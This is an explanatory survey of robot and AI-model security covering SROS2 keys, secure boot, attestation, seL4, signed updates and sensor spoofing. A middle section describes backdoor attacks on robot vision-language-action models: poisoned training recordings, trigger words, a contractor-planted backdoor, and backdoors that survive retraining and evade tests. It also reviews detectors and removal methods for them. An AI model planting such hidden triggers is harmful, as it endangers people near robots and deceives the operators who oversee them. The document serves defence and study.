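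These findings describe SROS2 as it was in 2022. According to the project's website, *secure sros2*, the development version of ROS 2 gained certificate revocation in July of that year, which lets an owner withdraw a certificate before it expires. Deng and colleagues describe the measures adopted at their suggestion as temporary and propose a different encryption scheme as a lasting solution. Revocation also takes effect only when the other robots receive notice of it, so a robot that has been offline could go on accepting a withdrawn certificate.

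The other way to become an insider is to steal a key. In *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems* (2025), Sakib, Martinez and colleagues demonstrated a proof of concept that compromised the software supply chain to steal a key store, the folder that holds the SROS2 files. Mejía and colleagues argue that an attacker with access to a machine's terminal gains little by changing these files, because the signatures would no longer match. The signatures do protect against changes, but they don't prevent theft, because a thief can copy the files without changing them.

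The damage from a stolen key depends on which key it is. A thief with the camera program's private key can impersonate the camera and publish false images, but can't send wheel commands. The certificate authority's private key would let the thief issue new identities and, if the same authority signs permissions, grant them any right. The authority's private key therefore does not belong on the robot, which needs only the authority's public certificate. The programs' private keys have to be on the robot, but protected hardware can make them harder to copy.

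### An authentic message with false content

Suppose the intruder in the camera program stops trying to send wheel commands and instead publishes yesterday's image of an empty aisle while a worker is kneeling there. The message passes every check because it comes from the genuine camera program, which is allowed to publish images, and has a matching authentication code and a new sequence number. The planner then plans a path through the worker. Stronger keys or stricter permissions wouldn't help, because the camera program has to publish images to do its job.

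Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, confirmed on a Franka robot arm that SROS2 delivers data as authentic even if someone altered them before SROS2 applied its protection. They propose that a trusted part of the sensor, such as a secure microcontroller, sign each measurement as it is taken, together with a counter that can only increase.

On the warehouse robot, the camera hardware might sign today's image together with the number 900,000. The planner has the camera's public key and accepts an image only if the signature matches and the number is higher than the last one. It therefore rejects yesterday's image, which has a lower number. The intruder can't renumber that image because the signature also covers the number, and can't sign a new one because the private key never leaves the camera hardware.

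The intruder could still delay all images by ten seconds, since their numbers would rise in the right order. The planner can detect this delay by comparing the image numbers with its clock. If the camera takes ten images a second, the numbers would be 100 lower than the clock implies.

Shen and colleagues suggest this remedy without building or testing it, and practical problems remain. Programs between the camera and the planner often compress an image or correct its distortion, and any such change invalidates the signature. The planner would need the original image, or the trusted hardware would have to do the processing, which would make it larger and harder to examine. Ten signatures a second are easy, but a wheel encoder that reports 1,000 times a second may need message authentication codes, which are faster. The program that checks those codes would hold a key that also lets it forge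 them.

Signing at the sensor protects measurements but not commands. The planner's software issues wheel commands, so an intruder who compromises it can still send harmful ones. Signed encoder readings would at least let a separate program detect that the wheels are not moving as the planner reports. A lidar facing a mirror will still sign false distances, so the robot also needs to check measurements against each other.

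## Intact software: secure start-up, isolation and attestation

A valid authentication code on a wheel command shows that the command came from the warehouse robot's planner, but an intruder may be controlling the planner. The owner therefore also needs evidence about the software itself. People who call a robot's software intact can mean any of three properties:

- *Approved start*: when the robot started, it loaded only software that its maker or owner had approved.
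- *Unchanged code*: the code now in the robot's memory is still that software.
- *Intended execution*: the code is running in the order and at the times its programmers intended, on data that nobody has corrupted.

A robot that started correctly on Monday may be running altered code by Wednesday. An attacker can also misuse code without altering it.

### Secure boot and measured boot

*Secure boot* allows only approved software to start by having each program check the next, beginning with the root of trust. In the warehouse robot, the permanent start-up code checks the signature on the boot loader, the small program that loads the operating system, and runs it only if the signature matches. The boot loader then checks the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel checks the robot's own programs. If someone has altered the planner's file on disk, the kernel's check fails and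 the planner doesn't start.

The chain checks only the software that the designer includes in it. If it ends at the kernel, nothing checks the planner or its AI model. Secure boot on the main computer also would not detect a change to firmware elsewhere in the robot, such as in the Go2's motor units.

*Measured boot* records what the robot loads but blocks nothing. Each stage computes a hash of the next one before starting it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters even one bit. A protected chip, often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), combines this hash with the value it already holds:

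new value = hash(old value, hash of the next stage)

Software can extend this value but can't reset it without restarting the robot. The boot loader records the kernel's hash before the kernel runs, so an altered kernel can't remove its own trace. The same stages in the same order always give the same final value, so anyone who knows the correct value can detect a deviation.

Secure boot keeps altered software from running, but it also stops the robot from starting when a worn-out disk has damaged a file. Measured boot records the software that loads and lets the robot start anyway, and whoever reads the record decides what to do. Makers can combine the two.

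### Protected areas for keys and critical code

A *trusted execution environment* is a part of the processor and memory that the ordinary operating system can't read or change. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), which covers drones, names Arm TrustZone as a prominent example for embedded systems. TrustZone divides a processor into a normal world, where Linux and ROS 2 would run, and a secure world for sensitive work such as handling cryptographic keys.

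If the planner's private key stays in the secure world, the planner can send data there and get a signature back. An intruder in the normal world then can't copy the key, which they could do if it were in an SROS2 key store in an ordinary folder. But an intruder who controls the planner can still request signatures on harmful commands while they remain in control.

Protected code can still run too late. *RT-TEE* argues that protecting confidentiality and integrity is not enough for drones and cars, because computations must also finish in time, for example before a car hits a pedestrian. If the normal operating system decides when the secure world may run, an intruder could delay a protected braking routine without changing it.

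AI models are harder to protect because they often run on graphics processors (GPUs). *Secure and Timely GPU Execution in Cyber-physical Systems* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2023) describes a prototype that protects GPU computations and their timing on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots. The prototype added 15.87% to the running time on average. At that rate, a 500 ms planning step would take about 79 ms longer, and the warehouse robot would travel 16 cm in that extra time.

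### Remote attestation

Before the fleet server gives the warehouse robot a task, it can ask for evidence of what the robot is running. *Remote attestation* does this in four steps:

1. Challenge: the server sends a fresh random number.
2. Measurement: a trusted component on the robot hashes the software in memory or reads the record from measured boot.
3. Signed reply: the component signs the result together with the random number, using a key that ordinary software can't read.
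4. Comparison: the server checks the signature and the number, then looks for the hash in its list of approved versions.

The random number stops a compromised robot from reusing an earlier reply. The drone survey lists such replays among the attacks that a scheme must withstand, along with attacks on the attestation infrastructure. For instance, an attacker who can edit the server's list could add the hash of a malicious version of the software.

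An attestation reply based on the measured-boot record proves that the robot started with approved software, while one based on a new hash of the memory proves that the code was unchanged when it was measured. *Privadome* (2022), a privacy system for delivery drones that run ROS, measures the drone's software at start-up and each application at launch. The paper acknowledges that the software could change after it is checked but before it is used.

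Frequent checks shorten this gap. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) counts a check as successful only if the software is valid, the evidence is recent and the answer arrives before a physical deadline that depends on the vehicle's situation. Using a simulated vehicle and measurements from a real TPM, the study found that the interval between attestations matters about as much as the time needed for a decision, and an operator can change the interval without new hardware.

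Suppose the warehouse robot attests every five seconds and each check takes half a second. If an attacker alters the code just after a measurement, the server detects the change 5.5 seconds later, when the robot has travelled 11 m. Halving the duration of the check shortens that distance by only 0.5 m, but attesting every second cuts it to 3 m.

### Measuring how a program runs

A hash of a program's code can't show that the program runs as intended. In *C-FLAT*, Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016) explain that an attacker who exploits a memory error can change the order in which pieces of a legitimate program run. This produces new behaviour without adding any code, so the hash still matches.

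Their system, C-FLAT, measures the program's control flow, the path it takes through its own code. Each time the program jumps from one block of instructions to another, a measurement engine in TrustZone updates a running hash:

new hash = hash(old hash, block just executed)

The verifier computes the hashes of all legitimate paths in advance and compares the signed result with them. Each number of loop repetitions would otherwise produce a different hash, so C-FLAT hashes the path through a loop separately and reports how many times the loop ran.

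Abera and colleagues tested C-FLAT on a Raspberry Pi running the software of a medical syringe pump, about 13,000 instructions long. It detected all three of their attacks. One made the pump dispense liquid without a request, which produced an unknown hash. The other two kept the program on legitimate paths and changed only data: the amount to dispense in one, and the table that identifies key presses in the other. A verifier could detect these two from the loop counts, but only by knowing how much liquid someone ordered or whether anyone pressed a key. The verifier of an autonomous robot may have no independent record of how often a planning loop should run.

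C-FLAT added 1.2 seconds of computing time when the pump dispensed 0.5 ml and 4.8 seconds when it dispensed 2 ml, which hardly matters if the infusion takes an hour. In a second test, it added 237 microseconds to each cycle of a temperature controller. The same delay would take almost a quarter of each cycle in the warehouse robot's 1,000 Hz motor loop.

Abera and colleagues excluded attacks that change data without affecting the program's path, such as replacing the coordinates of a packing station. *OAT* presents a later system for small embedded devices that also addresses these data-only attacks.

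### From single operations to whole missions

Autopilots are much harder to measure than a syringe pump. *ARI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 3.1 million control-flow events per second in the drone autopilot ArduCopter. Recording them all with existing methods added 522% to the running time, too much for the drone to fly.

The ARI system divides the software into isolated compartments. It logs control flow only in compartments the developer considers critical and values only for critical variables, but it logs the time of every transfer between compartments. The time stamps matter because an attacker can destabilise a drone just by making the timing of its control commands irregular. The researchers simulated such an attack by making ArduCopter skip GPS updates, and the irregular timing was clearly visible in ARI's records.

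On ArduCopter, ARI added at most 17.2% to the average running time. On a real quadcopter, the average running times of all 22 regular tasks stayed within their limits, though an unusually slow run could still have exceeded one. For the syringe pump and an oxygen concentrator, the researchers also calculated the worst case, and both devices still met their deadlines.

Checking the records took up to 10.37 minutes per hour of flight, and a drone with a poor connection may deliver them only after landing. ARI can therefore show an operator that a flight went wrong, but perhaps too late to save the drone. Detection also depends on what the developer chooses to record. In a study, 21 developers made suitable choices in 93.7% of first attempts, but they knew which attacks they had to detect.

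Industrial controllers typically lack the hardware for remote attestation, so *PAtt* (Ghaeini, Chan and colleagues, 2019) uses the robot's movements as the reply to the verifier. It measures the controller's memory and translates the result into small changes in the order of the robot's operations. These changes don't affect the job, but they leave a distinctive pattern in the sensor readings, which the verifier compares with the expected one.

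On a real controller connected to a robot arm, PAtt detected manipulated control logic and false sensor reports with 97% accuracy against the attacks tested. The verifier can reach a result only after the arm has made the movements, so detection takes at least as long as the movements do. The accuracy figure combines missed attacks with false alarms, and a factory would need to know each rate separately before letting the system stop a production line.

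In *ARTO*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) consider the delay of control-flow attestation incompatible with real-time control. Their system splits the program's path into segments and checks part of the program's behaviour on the vehicle, which can prevent damage instead of only explaining it after landing. A remote verifier performs the complete check. The system also protects critical variables. In tests on robotic vehicle autopilots, the extra running time stayed within real-time limits.

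*Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) aims at a narrower guarantee. It deals with proofs of execution, which are evidence that a particular piece of software ran on a microcontroller that may be compromised. A lidar could use such a proof to show that its approved measuring code produced a reading. According to Wang and colleagues, however, these proofs can't detect an attack that hijacks the program's control flow.

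### HACMS and the seL4 kernel

Isolation limits what an intruder can reach, even if nobody detects the intrusion. A *separation kernel* is a small operating-system core that divides a computer into compartments and permits only the communication between them that the designer specified. The kernel enforces these boundaries, so a flaw in it could let an intruder cross all of them.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). The programme first gave a red team, a group of professional attackers, six weeks with the unprotected vehicles, including documentation and source code. The red team found serious flaws in all of them and took control of a quadcopter in flight (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*).

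Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, DARPA (2025) reports, rewriting about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines. They wrote its flight control functions in Ivory, a language that rules out common memory errors. They proved three properties of the new system:

- It has no memory errors of the kind that let attackers take over programs.
- It discards every message that is malformed or not authenticated.
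- Every valid command that reaches the quadcopter eventually takes effect at the motors.

"Eventually" sets no deadline, so the third proof alone does not show that a stop command takes effect in time.

The red team again received the source code and all design documents and had six weeks to disrupt the quadcopter by radio, but failed. At that stage the quadcopter could do almost everything the original could, including about 80% of its satellite-guided navigation between waypoints.

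The same methods were used in Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry pilots. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues explain in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that each aircraft had two computers. A mission computer communicated with the ground and ran additional equipment such as a camera, while a flight computer controlled the motors or rotors. The mission computers used seL4, a separation kernel with a machine-checked mathematical proof that its executable code behaves exactly as its specification requires. Further proofs show that seL4 enforces the boundaries between compartments, so a program can read or change another's data only through permitted channels.

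Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a video in which a red team exploited a flaw in an unprotected quadcopter's camera, overwrote the encryption keys for its radio link and flew the aircraft back to their own base. If seL4 confines the camera software to a compartment with no channel to the keys, the same flaw does not give the attacker control of the aircraft. In HACMS's final test, the red team attacked the Little Bird in flight with two test pilots on board and failed. DARPA says nobody has hacked the system since.

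### What the proofs assumed

The proofs and tests had limits:

- Fisher and colleagues assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers had no physical access. Someone who opens a robot's case is outside these results.
- Cofer and colleagues treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft. A stolen identity therefore defeats the protection.
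- Radio jamming remained possible. The researchers could only specify what the aircraft should do when its link failed.
- The Little Bird's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such a proof. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because the mission computer isolated it from the outside world.
- Most of the tool that assembled the final software had no formal verification either.

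The proofs about seL4 also apply only if seL4 is the kernel that starts, which is a reason to combine it with secure boot.

The red team's failure is good evidence because its members had the source code and, according to Aviation Today (2016), came from two outside organisations, Draper and AIS. In 2021, DARPA let hackers at DEF CON attack the quadcopter, and Gernot (2021) reported on the seL4 mailing list that they also failed. The red team's six weeks of unsuccessful attacks do not rule out a flaw. The mathematical proofs cover every possible input, but only for the properties they state.

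*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) examines the assumption that authorised commands are legitimate. The researchers added a component that checks commands to a HACMS-style drone for harmful content, and it recognised all three attacks they had devised. In an emulator, isolation raised the average delay only from 3.4 to 3.8 ms for ArduPilot, the autopilot family that includes ArduCopter, but from 1.0 to 6.7 ms for PX4, another autopilot. The command check added about 0.25 ms to each.

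### An approved program with a flaw

Suppose the warehouse robot's camera program contains a memory error that the maker missed. The program carries the maker's signature, and nobody has modified it. An attacker exploits the error while the robot is running.

| What the attacker does | Approved start | Unchanged code | Intended execution | What could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs existing code in a new order | Holds | Holds | Fails | Control-flow attestation |
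| Changes only stored data | Holds | Holds | Fails | Checks on critical variables |
| Loads new code into memory | Holds | Fails | Fails | A new hash of the memory |

Secure boot worked as intended in all three cases, because it checked the program before the attack. Restarting the robot removes code that exists only in memory, and secure boot blocks any changed program files it covers. But the approved program still contains the flaw, so the attacker can exploit it after every restart until the maker fixes it.

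A memory error in the Wi-Fi setup code of Unitree's G1 gave the attacker root access. The code was part of the robot's own firmware, so a signature check at start-up would not have stopped the attack. If a separation kernel had confined the setup code to its own compartment, the error would have exposed only that compartment and its permitted channels.

On the warehouse robot, isolation would likewise stop the intruder from accessing the planner's memory or the wheel commands. But the intruder could still send the planner false images through the camera program's permitted channel, and even a planner proved correct would act on them.

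## Genuine updates and AI models: what a signature proves

Secure boot accepts any software with the maker's valid signature, so its protection depends on how the maker signs and distributes updates. A valid signature proves only that someone signed this exact file with the maker's private key, not that the maker approved the file or that the software in it is current or harmless.

If an update carries only one signature, an attacker can get around it in four ways:

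- *Stolen key*: the attacker signs a malicious update with the maker's own key.
- *Old version*: the attacker sends the warehouse robot last year's planner, which the maker signed before anyone found its flaw.
- *Withheld update*: the attacker blocks the repaired planner. To the robot, this looks the same as a month in which the maker released nothing.
- *Mixture*: the attacker combines a new planner with old camera software. Both are genuine, but the planner misreads the old image format.

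### Four signing roles

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification for distributing software securely. According to API Evangelist, a website about software interfaces, TUF assumes that attackers will eventually compromise the repository, the server that holds the updates. It therefore limits what an attacker can do with any one key by dividing signing among four roles, each with its own keys and its own small file of metadata, or information about the updates.

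| Role | What it signs | What this prevents or reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The valid keys for every role | Continued use of a stolen key |
| Targets | The hash and length of each update file | Altered or invented updates |
| Snapshot | The versions that belong together | Mixtures |
| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot, with an early expiry date | Withheld updates |

Each metadata file also has a version number. The robot stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any file with a lower one, which stops an attacker from passing off an old planner as new.

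Nmap's *TUF client spec*, an early specification for programs that download updates, requires the update process to end with an error if metadata has expired. If the timestamp expires after one day and the robot's clock is right, the robot detects within a day that someone may be withholding updates. It still doesn't have the update, so the owner has to decide whether the robot should continue, slow down or stop.

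An attacker who briefly holds the snapshot and timestamp keys could exploit version numbers by announcing version 1,000,000, after which the robot would reject the genuine version 9 as outdated. The Update Framework lists this among the attacks an update system must withstand. The maker recovers by using the root role to replace the stolen keys, and the robot then discards the version numbers it accepted under the old keys.

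### One update, two repositories

Uptane adapts TUF to road vehicles, which contain many small computers. The warehouse robot has a similar structure, with a main computer, a camera module and motor controllers. Uptane uses two repositories. The Image repository holds every release, and because releases are rare, the maker can keep this repository's most important keys offline. The Director repository selects the releases for each vehicle, so its keys have to be online.

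Suppose the maker has repaired a flaw in planner 7 and wants to deliver planner 8:

1. A build server turns the developer's code into an update file. Two of three release managers check the file and sign its hash and length.
2. The Image repository publishes this metadata with a new snapshot and timestamp.
3. The robot sends the Director a signed list of the software on each of its computers.
4. The list shows planner 7 and camera software 4. Planner 8 needs camera software 5, so the Director signs an instruction to install both.
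5. The robot's main computer checks the signatures, expiry dates and version numbers from both repositories. Both must give the same hash for each file.
6. The main computer downloads the files, computes their hashes and passes the camera software to the camera module, which makes its own check.
7. The robot installs both updates at its charging station and reports its new versions to the Director.

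An attacker who takes over the Director can't make the robot accept a fake planner, because the Image repository won't have signed it. They could still withhold updates or choose an unsuitable combination of genuine ones. A simpler component, such as a camera module with little memory, may check only the Director's signature. An attacker who controls both the Director and the robot's main computer could then give it malicious software.

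The two repositories don't protect against a compromised build server in step 1. The release managers could detect an altered file by building the same code on a separate computer and comparing hashes, if the build process gives identical files each time.

### The arithmetic of thresholds

TUF lets the maker require several signatures for a role. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each of three keys, independently, and needs two. The thief can succeed by stealing exactly two keys, which can happen in three ways, or all three:

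3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

If two of three signatures are required, the probability that an attacker can sign an update is about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single key. Requiring all three would reduce it to about 0.01%, but the maker could no longer sign anything if it lost one key. If the maker also has a 5% chance of losing each key, it has a 14.3% chance of losing at least one. With two of three, the maker is locked out only if it loses at least two keys, which also has a probability of about 0.7%.

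These numbers apply only if each theft is independent of the others. If all three keys are on the same server, one break-in exposes them all, so a 5% chance of a break-in means a 5% chance of a forged update. Even if the keys are on separate devices, a 1% chance that one event exposes all three, such as a flaw in the signing software they share, raises the total probability of a forged update to about 1.7%. The maker should therefore give the keys to different people, in different places and preferably on different types of device.

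### Installation, recovery and downgrade

A genuine update can still fail, so many devices have two partitions, separate areas of storage that each hold a complete system. The warehouse robot keeps running planner 7 from partition A while it writes planner 8 to partition B, so a power cut during writing does no harm. It then restarts from B and, before moving, checks that the sensors respond, the brakes work, and the planner responds in time. If B fails three times, the boot loader returns to A.

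The robot has to restore a compatible set of programs. If planner 8 fails but camera software 5 works, restoring planner 7 alone creates the mix of versions that the snapshot should prevent. Apertis' *System updates and rollback*, a guide for embedded devices, includes applications and operating systems with different release schedules among its use cases. Each separate schedule adds combinations that the maker has to test.

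Recovery from faulty updates conflicts with protection against old versions. If the robot can always return to planner 7, an attacker can make planner 8 fail and then exploit the flaw in planner 7 that planner 8 fixed. But if the robot blocks planner 7 as soon as it saves planner 8, a faulty update could leave it with no working planner.

A common compromise is to store the lowest permitted version in protected hardware and raise it only after the new software passes its tests. Until then, the robot can return to planner 7. An attacker who keeps making the tests fail can hold the robot at the old version, but the robot's reports to the Director will show that it hasn't moved to the new one.

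Some faults appear only after the robot has raised the minimum version it accepts. *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (2021), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, requires a rising sequence number so that attackers can't revert an update against the responsible authority's policies. The authority can still approve a return to older code. If planner 8 turns out to brake too late, the maker can sign planner 7's code again as version 9. This brings back planner 7's flaw, but by the maker's choice rather than an attacker's. Until version 9 arrives, the robot may have to drive slowly or stand still.

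### Signing a model and recording its origin

The planner's AI model often reaches the robot the same way as the robot's other software. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places wireless updates, training computers and shared datasets in one layer of a robot's architecture. A change to a dataset can therefore reach every robot in a fleet through ordinary updates.

A model consists mainly of weights, the numbers learned in training. The maker can hash and sign them like any other file. Seven billion weights of two bytes each take up 14 GB, so the robot would normally check the file when loading the model, not in every control cycle. The signature also has to cover the other files that affect the model's behaviour, such as the one used to convert its output into distances and angles. If someone doubles the scale in that file, the robot will move twice as far as it should,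 even though the weights are intact.

VicOne claims in a blog post on model poisoning that most organisations with AI-enabled robots do not check the integrity of their models' weights. The claim needs independent confirmation because VicOne has a commercial interest in it.

Signed weights show which model the maker released. Two further documents describe how the maker produced it:

- A *provenance record* is a signed statement of who trained the model, when, with which code and from which data and earlier model.
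- A *bill of materials* lists the components of a product, including its datasets, software libraries and ready-made models.

If the warehouse robot's maker learns that a contributor has tampered with a public dataset, these documents show which models used it and which robots have those models. But a dishonest training company can sign a false record. Attestation of the training computer could provide evidence that the computer ran a certain program on certain files, but it can't show that the people who supplied those files were honest.

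### A correctly signed model with a backdoor

In data poisoning, an attacker alters some of the examples a model learns from. The altered examples can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. If the maker then signs the model without noticing the backdoor, the signature is valid and every copy of the model contains the backdoor.

Bühler and Schutera (2026) showed in *!Imperio, smolVLA* that a few altered training recordings can make a robot fail when its instruction contains a trigger word. They trained smolVLA, a small open vision-language-action model, to put a Lego brick on a black square with a real robot arm, using 320 clean recordings and three altered ones. When the instruction contained the trigger word, the arm failed in all 90 trials. Without the word, it completed the task about half the time, as it did without poisoning.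 With only one altered recording in the training data, the success rate with the trigger word was still reduced to 6.7%.

Part of this drop came from the trigger word itself, which alone reduced the success of an unpoisoned model to 27.8%, apparently because its training data contained no such instruction. The experiment covered only one task, one model and one trigger word. To poison the same share of a community collection of 22,900 recordings, an attacker would need to add about 230 altered ones, but Bühler and Schutera leave open whether the attack works at that scale.

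In *BadVLA* (2025), the attacker trains the model, as a contractor might for a robot maker. The attacker first changes how the model represents images that contain the trigger, then trains the rest of the model on clean data. A customer who inspected only the data from that last stage would find nothing wrong. In simulation, the attack worked on four variants of OpenVLA, an open model with about 7 billion weights, and on another model, SpatialVLA.

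*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), accepted for the robotics conference IROS 2026, describes an attack on language models that write a list of steps, such as "find apple" and "pick up apple", for other software to carry out. The large model stays clean on a central server, and the backdoor is in a small add-on that adapts it to one robot's tasks. Checking a signature on the large model alone would therefore not detect the attack. The researchers also had a real robot arm carry out a harmful plan with a toy knife and a toy hand.

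| Attack | What the attacker controls | Share of data altered | Models tested | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Entire training process | Not applicable | Four OpenVLA variants, SpatialVLA | Attack success of 96–98% on average for OpenVLA |
| MuTRAP | Data or training for the add-on | 10% in most tests | Seven language models | All harmful steps in 97–100% of plans |
| !Imperio | A few training recordings | About 1% | smolVLA | Robot completed 0% of tasks |

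BadVLA's success rate measures how often the attack makes the robot fail, while MuTRAP's measures how often the attack produces a particular harmful plan. A robot that fails may drop its load or stop harmlessly, so BadVLA's 98% success rate does not mean an attacker can steer the robot 98% of the time.

Simple data poisoning also had different results across the studies. In the BadVLA experiments it ruined the model, which then failed every task even without the trigger, but Bühler and Schutera succeeded with it on a real arm. The BadVLA comparison taught the model random movements, whereas Bühler and Schutera taught it a single fixed position, which may be easier to learn. The failure in the BadVLA comparison is therefore weak evidence that robot models resist poisoned data.

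Ordinary tests would not have exposed the backdoors. Al Nahian and colleagues ran plans for six household tasks in a simulator. Clean planners based on five of the language models completed 37–69% of the tasks on average, and the backdoored versions completed 45–71%. Looking for strange objects in the scene may not help either. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the arm's starting position as the trigger and reports success rates above 90% on five vision-language-action models and five real-world tasks.

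### Detecting a backdoor during operation

A detector can look for unusual activity inside the model while the robot works. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) first records the model's internal values during clean runs. If a new camera image produces values outside the normal range, the system covers small parts of the image one at a time. When covering a part brings the values back to normal, the system replaces that part with a plausible background and gives the repaired image to the model.

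In simulation, the defence reduced the success rate of BadVLA from 100% to 7% on average, and that of INFUSE, a backdoor that survives further training on clean data, to about 2%. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each attack. Recovery was less complete on a real arm. With the trigger present, the defence raised the number of runs in which the arm completed its task from 1 to 15 out of 30 on one task and from 1 to 24 on another. With no trigger, the arm completed 17 and 28 runs.

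Fu and colleagues limit their claim to triggers that occupy a small part of the image. *TMT* (2026) presents another detector and compares it with TrustVLA on tasks that neither detector had seen during preparation. The attacks in the comparison include BadVLA, GoBA (which redirects the robot to a different goal) and the one in *DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which forces a single action such as opening the gripper.

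| Attack | TMT: detected | TMT: false alarms | TrustVLA: detected | TrustVLA: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | 83.4% | 8.6% | 18% | 50.9% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

TMT used its own adaptation of the rival system, which may have put that system at a disadvantage. DropVLA is also partly outside TrustVLA's scope, because its trigger included a word in the instruction. The GoBA result is harder to excuse, since GoBA uses a physical object as its trigger and Fu and colleagues say they cover such objects. A high detection rate for one backdoor is evidently a poor guide to the rate for another.

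TMT also has practical limits. If the warehouse robot makes 200 trips a day, a false-alarm rate of 8.6% would stop it about 17 times a day. When the detector had clean examples of every task, the false-alarm rate for GoBA fell to 0.6%, or about one stop a day, and detection rose to 95.4%. A warehouse with a few repeated tasks therefore suits such a detector better than a home does.

The detector took an average of 5.7 requests to the model to detect DropVLA on new tasks. At one request a second, the warehouse robot would travel about 11 m in that time. One of the detector's two parts needs an earlier incident on a familiar task to select which layers of the model to monitor. Without this part, the detector caught only 15.2% of DropVLA runs on new tasks, so the first attack on a robot may be the hardest to catch.

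### Removing a backdoor

Training a suspect model further on clean data, the obvious remedy, did not work against BadVLA. After researchers retrained the model for other tasks, the attack's average success rate was still 91–98%. Fu and colleagues tried resetting some of the weights that had changed most in training, but this barely affected BadVLA and only reduced INFUSE's success rate to about 60%. Removing parts of the network, another standard method, destroyed the model's normal abilities.

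*TMT* reports better results from retraining a copy of the backdoored model to respond to each scene, both with and without the trigger, as the original does when the trigger is absent. With the trigger present, task success rose from almost zero to between 92% and 96%. Without it, success changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. But the method needs examples that contain the trigger, so the defender must already have found it.

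Repairing a backdoored model changes its weights, so the repaired model needs a new signature. The old version's signature remains valid, and that version may still be in the robot's second partition. The maker therefore has to raise the lowest permitted version for models as well as programs, or the robot could reload the backdoored model during an ordinary recovery.

### What provenance, testing and runtime limits contribute

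Provenance helps most before training, when the maker can refuse data from unknown contributors, and after poisoned data is discovered, when the maker can find every robot that has an affected model. It does not reveal a poisoned recording from a trusted contributor.

Behavioural testing measures how a model performs under the tested conditions. If 3,000 random trips pass without a collision, the maker can be about 95% confident that the collision rate under those conditions is below 0.1%. But an attacker could choose a trigger that never occurred in those trips and causes a collision whenever it appears. Testers can add unusual words, objects and starting positions, but they can't try every combination.

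Runtime limits do not require anyone to find the trigger. A separate controller can stop the warehouse robot whenever a person is too close, whether the dangerous command came from a backdoor, a programming error or a stolen password. However, the controller only prevents actions that break its rules. If a backdoor sent the robot to the wrong packing station at a safe speed, the controller would not stop it, and the warehouse would have to find the mistake by checking its stock.

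## Truthful measurements: detecting and withstanding false sensor signals

The controller that stops the warehouse robot near people relies on a laser scanner to detect them. If an attacker makes the scanner report an empty aisle, the controller lets the robot keep driving. *Secure Perception*, from UT Austin's Radionavigation Lab, calls this a *field attack* because the attacker manipulates the physical field that a sensor measures, such as radio waves, sound or magnetism. Field attacks work even against a robot whose software, data and networks are secure and whose sensors sign their measurements.

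### False measurements and altered scenes

A measurement is *false* if the sensor reports something that is not there or misses something that is. For example, an attacker's laser pulses can make a lidar report a wall in an open aisle. Comparing sensors helps here because the camera doesn't see the wall. With a misleading sign, the camera takes a correct picture of a real sign, but an AI model later misinterprets it. Comparing sensors doesn't help in this case because every camera would show the same sign.

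The mirror in the aisle is a harder case because the lidar's measurement is false even though nobody has aimed a laser at the sensor, and there may be no attacker at all. Feng and colleagues note that a malicious laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can produce the same failure. A detector can treat both alike, but its designer must allow for an attacker who, unlike a reflection, may adapt to the detector.

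### How attackers reach each sensor

Satellite signals rarely get through a warehouse roof, but a yard version of the robot that carries goods between buildings could use them to navigate. Its receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from at least four satellites and uses the resulting distances to calculate its position. *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway*, a European Space Agency article about a yearly test event, distinguishes three kinds of interference. Jamming drowns out the real signals, so the receiver can't calculate its position. Spoofing uses false signals to give it a wrong position. In meaconing, the attacker captures real signals and rebroadcasts them nearby.

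A lidar times the reflections of its own laser pulses, so an attacker can fake reflections by aiming another laser at it. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports position errors of at least 4.2 m, more than a typical lane width, in real-world tests of three programs that locate a vehicle by matching laser scans. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier attacks of this kind depended on surroundings with few distinctive shapes. The new attack it presents also works in cities and buildings, by adding a false wall that moves slowly enough for the matching software to accept it. In simulation, this attack shifted the estimated position by at least 3 m in 87.2% of trials on average, compared with 22.8% for the older method.

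In an indoor test with a real lidar, the attack succeeded close to 100% of the time against all three programs. This figure comes from running each program 100 times on recorded data with different random starting values, so it is good evidence of how the programs react to false points but weaker evidence of how often an attacker could keep a laser on a moving robot. The attacker also has to know the lidar's scan pattern. Some newer lidars randomize the timing of their pulses or give the pulses a signature, so they can reject most reflections they did not cause. Nagata and colleagues expect their attack to be less effective against these lidars, although an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses might still succeed.

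Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation without an outside signal, so radio and lasers don't affect them. But many contain tiny vibrating parts that respond to sound of the right pitch, and an attacker with a loudspeaker can make a drone's gyroscope report a rotation that isn't happening. Legged robots depend heavily on inertial sensors. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, warns that false readings from inertial sensors, joint encoders or foot-contact sensors can cause drift in the robot's estimate of its position and speed, which affects its balance as well as its navigation.

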